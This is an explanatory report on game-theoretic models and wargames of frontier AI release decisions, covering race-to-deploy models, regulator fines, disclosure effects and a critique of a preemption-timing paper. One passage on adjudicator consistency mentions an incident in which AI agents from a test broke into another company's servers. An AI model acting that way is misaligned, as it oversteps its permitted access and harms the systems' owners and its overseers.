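# Wargames and Game-Theoretic Models of Frontier AI Release Decisions

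## The release decision and the two ways of modelling it

A release decision is a developer's choice to release an AI model publicly, delay it, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. The choice is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because attackers often want the same abilities that customers will pay for, such as finding flaws in software. Rival firms with similar models face the same decision at about the same time, and a government may set rules that change what the developer gains or loses from each option.

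Researchers study situations like this in two ways. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The theorist writes down the players, their moves and a number for each result, then works out what each player would do. In a wargame, people play the opposing actors, and their decisions change what happens next.

### The moves

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists the release options that much later work starts from. It sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Withholding a model is at the closed end. When newspapers report a release, they usually mean hosted or API access for anyone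 who signs up, with the model still on servers the developer controls.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer cannot reverse this. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note that a developer has little means of monitoring a downloaded model or revoking access to it. They also distinguish release from access, since a model can be free to download but too expensive for most people to run. At early-2025 prices, the chips needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000.

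Staged release starts with a small group and widens later. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), this gives the developer time to watch for faults while it can still update or shut down every copy with little disruption. The same work describes a staged route to open weights, in which the developer offers API access first and publishes the parameters only if it is confident they pose minimal systemic risk. A plain delay also gives the developer time, but it learns only what its own testers find. Many formal models ignore this distinction and give the firm two options, release or delay. Others use a different pair of options, such as *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), where the choice is between a public release, which gives attackers and defenders the new model at the same time, and a pre-release to defenders alone.

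A rival chooses from the same list, usually without knowing what the developer has decided. In some models, the choice is when to release.

The regulator's moves differ because they change the terms on which firms choose. A standard sets what a developer must do or what a model must achieve. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which set standards for conduct on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A minimum standard is stricter and forbids release until the model reaches a set level of safety or quality. A fine adds a financial cost to breaking a rule.

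A waiting period delays the release of a finished model for a fixed time. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary one. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, developers may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order bars using the scheme for mandatory licensing.

An access rule limits who may use a model. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the US Commerce Department imposed one in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its model Claude Fable 5 and giving the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic responded by disabling access to the most powerful version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, under which regulators would run the tiers of access that developers now run themselves.

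### Two firms and a table of numbers

In this example, two firms, a developer and a rival, each have a finished AI model. Each firm either releases now or delays, say for three months of further testing, and chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. A payoff is the number the game assigns to a player for an outcome. The table lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
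|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Developer releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, but their order reflects how each outcome would affect the firms. A firm that releases alone wins customers and gets 4. If both delay, they share the market, sell better-tested products and get 3 each. If both release, they share the market but sell less-tested products and get 2 each. A firm that waits while the other releases gets 1.

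A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the rival delays, the developer gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 by delaying and 2 by releasing. Releasing is the developer's best response in both cases, so it does not need to guess what the rival will do. The rival's payoffs mirror the developer's, so it releases too.

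Both firms therefore release and get 2 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A firm that switched to delay would drop from 2 to 1. Both firms would prefer the 3 they would each get if both delayed, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, because either firm could then get 4 by releasing. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it would still hold with 400 in place of 4.

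The result depends on that order of payoffs, though. Suppose customers blame the first firm to release for the first accident, so that releasing alone earns 2.5 instead of 4. A firm that expects its rival to delay now does better by delaying too (3 against 2.5), while a firm that expects a release still releases. Both delaying and both releasing are then equilibria, and the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other to delay. The claim that competition forces firms to release early therefore assumes that a firm earns more by releasing alone than it does when both delay, and game theory can't establish whether that is true.

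One firm might try to solve the problem through commitment, which in game theory means binding oneself to a move before the others choose. If the developer commits to delay, the rival's best response is to release, and the developer gets 1. A conditional commitment to copy whatever the rival does works better. The rival then gets 3 for delaying and 2 for releasing, so it delays. But the developer has to see the rival's choice before making its own, and something has to enforce the commitment, because once the rival has delayed, the developer could get 4 by releasing.

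### Adding a regulator

A regulator can bind the firms from outside. Suppose it requires approval before release, which takes the three months, and detects an unapproved release with probability *p*. It fines a firm it catches an amount *F*, in the same units as the payoffs. The expected fine for an unapproved release is then *pF*.

If the rival delays, the developer gets 3 for delaying and 4 − *pF* for releasing. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 for delaying and 2 − *pF* for releasing. Delaying is better in both cases when *pF* is greater than 1. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both delay, and the equilibrium payoffs are 3, 3. The fine must be above 2 if the regulator catches half of all unapproved releases, and above 10 if it catches a tenth of them.

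The threshold is 1 because a firm gains 1 by releasing, whatever the other firm does. It therefore depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their order. Suppose releasing alone earned 5, so that the gain from releasing against a rival that waits was 2, and the expected fine was 1.5. A firm would still do better by releasing if its rival waited (3.5 versus 3), but not if its rival released (0.5 versus 1). One firm would therefore release and the other would wait.

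If the rival is outside the regulator's reach, for instance in another country, the fine applies only to the developer. The rival still releases, because releasing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the developer delays, and 2 instead of 1 if the developer releases. When the rival releases, the developer gets 1 by delaying and 2 − *pF* by releasing, so it delays if *pF* is above 1. The developer then gets 1 and the rival gets 4. The next table shows the payoffs for an expected fine of 1.5.

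| Choices | No fine | Fine on both firms | Fine on the developer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the developer releases | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| Only the rival releases | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| Both release | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| Equilibrium | Both release | Both delay | Only the rival releases |

The same fine that helped both firms in the third column leaves the developer worse off in the fourth than it would be with no regulator. The table doesn't show whether the public is better off, because it includes only the outcomes for the firms. One untested model on the market may do less harm than two, or nearly as much if attackers need only one. Economists call harm of this kind, which falls on people other than the one deciding, an externality.

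The regulator is not really a player here either, because it has no payoff and makes no choice after announcing *p* and *F*. In a Stackelberg game, where one player commits first and the others respond, the regulator would set the fine with the firms' responses in mind. The firms would also consider whether it intends to collect, and would treat the fine as zero if the government were likely to forgive a popular product.

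The firms also have to know the rule. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, complains that the American review scheme had no published criteria or defined timelines in its first two months. She suspects that labs went along because resisting looked worse for them than complying. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she contrasts this with the export rules for encryption, which for decades listed the bit lengths that brought a product under control, so a company could look them up. Under the 2026 scheme, a nominally voluntary wait seems to carry an unwritten *F*, and a developer has to guess its size.

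### What happens when people play

People began playing the prisoner's dilemma almost as soon as it was devised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. The players often cooperated. This does not refute the reasoning above, which concerns a single round, because players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. But it shows why someone might want to watch people decide instead of computing what they should do.

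Wargames are the older of the two methods. Prussian officers developed the modern form in the 1820s, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says there is still no single accepted definition. Political scientists have settled on four features, none of which requires the scenario to involve war. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, quotes them from the article under review: "human players, immersed in scenarios, bounded by rules, and motivated by consequence-based outcomes".

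In a wargame of the release decision, one team plays the developer, another the rival and a third the regulator, each with a written brief. The developer's team can announce a move that is not in any cell of the table, such as giving the model to forty banks, telling the regulator about a flaw and leaking the rival's test results. A facilitator then decides what happens as a result, using rules, dice, judgement or some mixture. This step is called adjudication, and the next turn begins from the new situation. A tabletop exercise is a looser version in which players discuss their responses to a scenario that a facilitator presents.

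A wargame does not produce an equilibrium. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (2026), who both work on nuclear strategy, call it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for best responses. They think a wargame is valuable for showing how and why players decide as well as what they decide, so the debrief after the game is essential. If the developer's team releases early, the useful finding may be that nobody in the room believed the regulator would enforce its fine. The two-firm game could not produce this finding because it takes *p* and *F* as known.

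A wargame's weak point is its adjudicator, whose rulings play roughly the same role as the invented payoffs in a formal model. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much outcomes depend on the adjudicator, using an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's servers. The exercise's roles include a lab, a regulator and rival labs. Epstein held the players' 378 actions and the dice fixed and varied only the adjudicator, which was always an AI system or a rulebook. Running the same adjudicator a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could adjust a rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number freely. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often that finding appeared.

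The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein is affiliated with the project that runs the exercise, and human facilitators may be either more consistent or less consistent than these judges. Still, practitioners have long had this worry. Tecott, who taught at the US Naval War College, writes that adjudicators sometimes steer a game in the direction they want without admitting it.

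### Three uses of a wargame

How much people can learn from a game depends on its purpose. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's gaming centre, describes teaching with classroom "mini-games" that take ten or fifteen minutes, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Students who play it feel the temptation to defect. But as Bartels notes, the teacher designs the whole scenario, so the students' choices are poor evidence about anything outside the classroom. Looser role-playing games let players bring in their own knowledge, but they may come away firmly convinced of something false. A teaching game about AI release can help a minister understand why firms might hurry, but it isn't evidence that they do.

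Other games explore a problem that nobody yet understands well. In 1905 a British general, James Grierson, ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34 days because too few transports were available, and planners went back to work on mobilisation. Exploratory games are good at revealing factors that everyone's plan has missed. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run can establish that something is plausible, but not that it is probable.

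The starting scenario also strongly influences the outcome. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* observes that designers tend to start from the worst case and that players then follow the course the scenario sets. A release game that opens with a rival two weeks from launch will probably end in a hurried launch.

Games of the third sort test a hypothesis and look much more like experiments. The designer runs the same game many times and changes one thing. For example, the designer might tell half the groups that the regulator catches most unapproved releases and the other half that it catches few, keeping everything else the same. If the first half delays more often, by a margin too large to be chance, the designer has evidence that detection affects the choice, at least among people like the players. Getting enough suitable players is the hard part. PolicyEd's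 *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a teaching film from the Hoover Institution, lists the right expertise and enough repetitions among the marks of a good analytic game and says that most games fall short in some way.

Specialists disagree about whether such a result is a prediction. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend using games to explain outcomes and caution against using them to forecast. Tecott, who reviewed the article, thinks this is too modest. She argues that if repeated games identify what causes a behaviour, they should improve estimates of when it will occur. She seems right for games with proper controls. Her own reservation is that players have less at stake than real decision-makers, since they know no real city will be destroyed. In a game about a release decision, the missing stake is money, because a volunteer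 playing a chief executive has no shareholders to answer to.

The two methods can also check each other. A RAND designer, quoted in Isegoria's *Successful games yield "a-ha moments"* (2017), describes a team that had built a game-theoretic model of conflict in space and was about to pay for a program to run thousands of cases. Before paying for it, the team had experts play a short version by hand to see whether people behaved as the model assumed.

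## Racing to deploy first: safety traded against speed

In the two-firm table, a firm either released its model or delayed it. Firms also choose how many precautions to skip before a release, which affects how dangerous it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as part of a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. The fastest team deploys, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. The competing teams are the only players, and the model includes no regulator or payoff for the public.

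### The rules of the race

Each team starts with a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner deploys, so the other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

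Capability and safety are on the same scale, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with haste. If *µ* is 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If *µ* is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in capability and haste decides the race.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

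Enmity (*e*) can be high even when rivals don't hate each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model, points out that losing is also worse when the prize is large. A country that comes second in building a slightly better tank has lost little, even to a bitter enemy. For an AI company, *e* would be low if the runner-up could still sell its model at a profit, and high if the winner took the whole market.

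### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *es* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

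If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Stronger teams are more careful because they are likely to win without skimping on safety.

When every team knows every capability, only the capability gap between the top two teams matters. If the leader has capability *x* and safety level *s*, and the runner-up has capability *y*, the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. The runner-up will cut its own safety to that level to win, but no further, because below that level winning is worth less than losing. The leader therefore has to match a score of *y* − (1 − *e*)*s*. It chooses a safety level of (*x* − *y*)/*e*, the highest that keeps its own score, *x* − *s*, high enough.

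In all three cases, a team whose calculated safety level would exceed 1 (complete safety) chooses 1. The chance of disaster with two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, is as follows.

| Teams know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(2*e*) | 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or 0 if *µ* is 2*e* or more |
| Only their own | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2*µ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if *µ* is below 1 + *e*; otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) |
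| Everyone's | (*x* − *y*)/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(3*e*) if *µ* is below *e*; otherwise *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²) |

### Two teams in numbers

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety, and A wins by 0.2 to −0.1 with no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A wins by 0.6 to 0.45, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, A sees that it leads by only 0.3 and cuts its safety level to 0.3, while B drops all its precautions. Both score 0.9, and A wins because ties go to the more capable team. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

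If B's capability is instead 0.1 and A knows only its own, A still chooses 0.6 and the risk is still 40 per cent. If A also knows B's capability, it sees that it leads by 1.1. B could not catch up even by dropping every precaution, so A chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero, whereas the same information increased the risk in the close race.

Which effect is larger on average depends on *e* and *µ*.

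| Enmity *e* | Range *µ* | Know nothing | Know own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when a developer knows neither its own capability nor its rival's. Compared with knowing only its own, knowing both raises the risk in two rows, makes no difference in one and lowers it in the last.

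When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, and that quickly becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, which become rare more slowly. At full enmity, doubling the range of capabilities (*µ*) from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33 to 8 per cent in the first case, but only from 42 to 23 per cent in the second.

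The teams also lose from this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a study of pledges to share very large AI profits, gives a formula for each team's average payoff in this race. With two teams and full enmity, the payoff is half the average safety level. In the table's first row, each team averages 0.5 when it knows nothing, 0.33 when it knows its own capability and 0.29 when it knows both teams' capabilities. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team responds sensibly to what it knows, and both end up worse off.

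Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities, *µ*, is wide. A larger field then makes a weak winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent if *µ* is 2, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent if *µ* is 4.

### Adding luck, and risk from the loser

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, however small the lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) set out to relax both in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the 2023 article.

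In the published version, Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins. If two teams' scores differ by *d*, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 86 per cent if *m* is 6 and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

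Risk is still lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. But in simulations of two teams with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, knowing the rival's capability as well as their own raises the risk when *m* is above about 6 and lowers it when *m* is below that.

When two teams know they are evenly matched, they cut corners on safety because a small gain in speed can decide the race. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning less, so both quickly become more careful. A weak team that doesn't know how capable its rival is has less reason to change, because the rival may be just as weak and cutting corners could still win.

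At high *m*, the direction of the effect is more striking than its size. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, which describe a race with no luck, give 49 per cent for the same values of *µ* and *e*, whether teams know only their own capability or each other's as well. For these values, then, disclosure seems to be harmful in races that are decisive but still involve some luck.

Where frontier AI falls on this scale is uncertain. The 2022 draft suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which methods will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that *m* is hard to quantify, and in their historical cases they infer it from how confident the people involved sounded.

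They also let the loser contribute to the risk, for example by running dangerous tests or deploying its own system. This makes teams less careful in most cases, because part of the benefit of a team's precautions now goes to its rival, and part of its own safety depends on what the rival does. The loser is also likely to be the weaker team, which tends to take fewer precautions. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, *µ* is 1.44 and nobody knows any capability, the safety level in a fully decisive race falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent. This version is closer to the AI market, where several companies deploy, and suggests that the original estimates of risk are too low.

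### Laggards, and the option to wait

In both models capability is fixed, so a team that holds back learns nothing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait and learn more before deploying a technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology and may move up a level each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, with *e* below 1.

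In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the lagging state's weaker technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Catching up lowers that risk, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. In that case catching up raises the risk, because the laggard then has something worth deploying.

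This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where two teams cut the most corners when they know they are close. The results differ because catching up only narrows the gap in the earlier model, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it also gives the laggard a safer way to compete. A company that catches up by learning how its model fails fits their account better than one that catches up by buying more chips.

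Some experimental evidence supports the concern that laggards are dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, and an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk. People might be more or less cautious if a disaster would also harm their rival.

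Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above 17 per cent the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. Research that cuts the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Where the model has several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one, so these results are best cases.

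### When disclosure helps

The worked example shows how overestimating a rival can lead a team to take needless risk. If B's capability is 0.1 but A believes it is 0.9, A cuts its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, although it could have won the race in complete safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues credit a 2021 version of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's work with finding that a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into speed. The November 2022 draft does not contain this result, because in its model both states always know each other's level of capability. A better-documented case of overestimation comes from the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them, and the US Air Force expected them to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues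 argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the American build-up.

They contrast this with the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind and pushed them to hurry. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile case doesn't fit the model well, because teams in the model may be uncertain about a rival's capability but never hold a false belief about it.

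Disclosure is most likely to reduce risk when one side is far ahead, when luck plays a large part in who wins, or when neither side would mind losing very much. It is most likely to increase risk when the sides are close, a small lead is enough to win, and losing would be very bad for them. But Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that a bitter rival that learns it is behind may gamble if its technology is good enough. Disclosing how a system works, and not just how capable it is, can also make a rival dangerous when it otherwise had no hope of catching up.

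A developer deciding whether to publish its test results may not know how far ahead it is, because that depends on what its rivals have not disclosed. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model this decision. In their model, teams either have the information or don't, and no team chooses whether to reveal it.

Disclosure might also help firms keep an agreement to slow down, a benefit none of these results captures. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the race Armstrong and colleagues describe happens all at once, so no team can respond to what another does. Over a longer period, firms might make such an agreement and keep to it as long as they can see that their rivals are doing the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result from the economists Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain.

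In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see a firm's progress only after a deployment lag, the time between building a model and releasing it. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because a firm that does so can build a larger lead before anyone can respond. Withholding a finished model may therefore protect the public from that model while making rivals less willing to slow down, because they can't tell whether the developer has stopped work or is building the next one.

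### What the race leaves out

In all three models, the race has one winner and ends when that winner succeeds or someone causes a disaster. AI companies instead release one system after another and share the market, so a company that loses one round can win the next, and one that makes a bad release can lose customers in later rounds. In other models, firms choose when to release, or safe and unsafe strategies spread as firms copy each other.

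None of these models includes a regulator either, so they have no minimum permitted *s* and no fines. They also leave out harm to anyone outside the race. The teams care about a disaster only because it ruins their own payoff, so a company that expected the public to bear most of the damage would take more risk than these models predict.

*Racing to the Precipice* does not let teams release to a limited group, and this is the omission that matters most for a release decision. In the model, a team can become safer only by becoming slower. With a staged release, a developer can look for faults while it earns revenue and shows customers that it is ahead, so it may gain some safety while giving up less speed than the model assumes. A rival could still respond by releasing to everyone, and the developer's losses would then depend on how many customers wait for its full release.

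## Two firms choosing when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that share a market and choose when to release. The model is a preemption game, a timing game in which each player gains by moving just before the rival, so both move earlier than they would like. Qi includes harm to the public in the score and compares four rules that a regulator might impose. As in the earlier two-firm game, the regulator isn't really a player, and attackers and users are represented only as a quantity of harm.

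Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan is the only author and marks the paper "preliminary and incomplete". It appeared on 31 March 2026 as a preprint without peer review, and there seems to be no later version. Few models combine a developer, a rival and a set of rules and give a number for each rule, so the paper is still worth working through. Qi's conclusion that waiting periods make released models worse would matter to any government considering one. However, that conclusion and the prediction that rivals release at the same time each rest on a step that does not hold.

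### Quality, harm and market share

Both firms start developing at time 0, and each picks one release date, *t*. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In Qi's worked example, quality is *q* = 1 − exp(−*γt*), where *γ* is the learning rate. If *γ* is 1, quality is 0.63 after one unit of time, 0.86 after two, and never quite reaches 1.

The harm from releasing a model of quality *q* is *h* = (1 − *q*)². A model of quality 0.5 causes harm of 0.25, and a perfect model causes none. Higher quality therefore always makes a model safer, which is a strong assumption for frontier models because they are often dangerous because of what they do well.

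The first firm to release gets a share *α* of the market and the second gets 1 − *α*. If they release together, each gets half. The shares don't depend on the size of the lead or on whose model is better. If *α* is 0.7, a firm that releases a day before its rival keeps 70 per cent of the market, even if the rival's model is much better.

A firm's payoff is exp(−*rt*) × *q* × its share, where *r* is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. Only the planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best total result for society, takes harm into account. The planner values each release at exp(−*rt*) × (*q*/2 − *λh*), where *λ* is the weight on harm, and welfare is the sum of these values over the two firms.

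### The dates in Qi's example

Qi sets the first-mover share *α* to 0.7, the learning rate to 1, the discount rate to 0.1 and the harm weight to 1. These values are illustrative, and Qi leaves calibration to later work.

A firm with no rival releases when the proportional growth rate of quality falls to the discount rate. That happens at *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality is 0.91. The planner would wait until *t* = ln 14, or about 2.64, when quality is 0.93. If the rates are annual, the firm releases nearly two and a half years after development starts, and the planner would release about three months later.

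Once one firm has released, the other has nobody left to beat, so it waits until time 2.40. The whole market would be worth 0.715 to a firm releasing then, and the second firm's 30 per cent share is worth 0.215. The first firm gets a larger share but releases a worse product. Leading is worth 0.124 at time 0.2, 0.215 at 0.38 and 0.400 at 1, so a firm would rather be second before 0.38 and first after it. If one firm planned to lead at 1, the other would release at 0.99, the first would respond by moving to 0.98, and so on down to 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Qi calls 0.38 the preemption time.

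Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 and that welfare is −0.587, compared with 0.705 at the planner's date. Almost all of the loss comes from each firm rushing to release before the other. If the firms ignored harm completely but did not fear being beaten to release, both would release at 2.40 and welfare would be 0.702. A larger harm weight would change that comparison.

### Qi's results for four rules

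Qi finds that a minimum quality standard of 0.93 makes both firms release at 2.64, which exactly matches the planner's result. Any weaker standard that binds is still better than none. Qi gives the EU AI Act as a real example, but cautions that a standard officials can't define precisely may only delay releases, and that firms may release first in countries without one.

Under a mandatory delay, a firm announces that its model is finished and then waits a fixed time before releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, much as a drug's formula stays fixed during regulatory review. Qi argues that firms respond by announcing earlier, by the full length of the wait. A wait of 0.19 would leave the release date at 0.38 but cut quality from 0.32 to 0.17 and lower welfare to −1.144.

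Voluntary commitments have no effect in the model if nothing enforces them. If they are binding, both firms can wait until time 2.40 to release, which gives a welfare of 0.702.

The last rule is a Pigouvian tax, a safety tax equal to the harm a release causes. It moves the preemption time from 0.38 to 0.78 and raises welfare to 0.109, which closes 54 per cent of the gap between no rules and the planner's result. The firms still rush because they still gain from being first, so Qi recommends combining the tax with a standard.

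### Would both firms release at 0.38?

The two checks below and the resulting recalculated figures are this report's own arithmetic from the payoffs Qi states and do not appear in the paper.

If both firms release at 0.38, they split the market and each gets 0.153. A firm that waits until 2.40 while its rival releases at 0.38 gets 0.215. Each firm would therefore rather wait, so the joint release is not a Nash equilibrium. Releasing just before the rival is also better than tying, because the earlier firm gets 70 per cent of the market instead of half. Qi uses this second argument in the paper's first lemma to rule out any shared release date before 2.40, but then asserts such a date in the proposition that follows.

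In equilibrium, one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, and each gets a payoff of 0.215. The leader would get 0.50 if it could wait until just before 2.40, but once 0.38 had passed, its rival would release first. This result depends on each firm seeing immediately whether the other has released. If the firms had to fix their dates in secret, no pair of dates would be stable.

Qi's joint-release result applies only to identical firms. In Qi's extension to unequal firms, the firm that develops faster releases first, and the slower one follows at the date it would choose with no rival.

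Two firms with these payoffs release about two units of time apart, so the first of Qi's testable predictions, that major releases should cluster, no longer follows. The paper cites the launches of November 2025 in support of that prediction. The gap between releases also reduces the harm from having no rules. The early release still lowers welfare by 0.29, but the late one raises it by 0.35, so the total is about +0.06 instead of −0.587. Qi's welfare formula gives each firm half the market regardless of which one leads. With the 70 and 30 per cent shares that the firms actually get, the total is −0.02. Either way, welfare in the unregulated market is about the same as with no release at all, which is much better than Qi's figure but still far below 0.705.

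### What the older theory predicts

In the theory Qi builds on, one firm usually leads and the other follows. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms choose when to adopt a technology, the threat of preemption equalises their earnings. The leader moves so early that it loses its advantage, as in the two payoffs of 0.215.

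They also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can adopt late and together. This can't happen with Qi's payoffs. Each firm would get 0.358 from a joint release at 2.40, but a firm that released a moment earlier would get 0.50, because even the shortest lead wins the whole 70 per cent. If a short lead won only a few extra customers, two AI companies might be able to wait without any agreement.

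Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) address ties in a peer-reviewed article, *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. If two firms try to invest at the same instant, one is chosen at random, and the other then decides whether to invest. Under this rule, the firm that lost the draw in Qi's game would wait, since joining yields 0.153 and following yields 0.215. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's own model, two firms never invest at the same time.

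With three or more firms, the first two investments can happen at the same time. Suppose being second is much more profitable than being third. Firms then race for second place, and the second investment comes early. To be first, a firm would have to invest even earlier and pay more for the technology, which isn't worthwhile if having the market to itself earns little more than sharing it with one rival. The first two firms therefore invest together. This may explain clustered AI releases better than Qi's account, since the frontier has more than two developers.

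Qi's version with more than two firms leaves out that mechanism, because all the followers get equal shares and so have no reason to race for second place. With three firms, the first release comes earlier, at 0.17, and the other two firms wait until 2.40. Qi concludes that adding competitors makes releases earlier and worse, and calls this the concentration paradox. In the corrected game, however, adding a competitor makes only the first release earlier.

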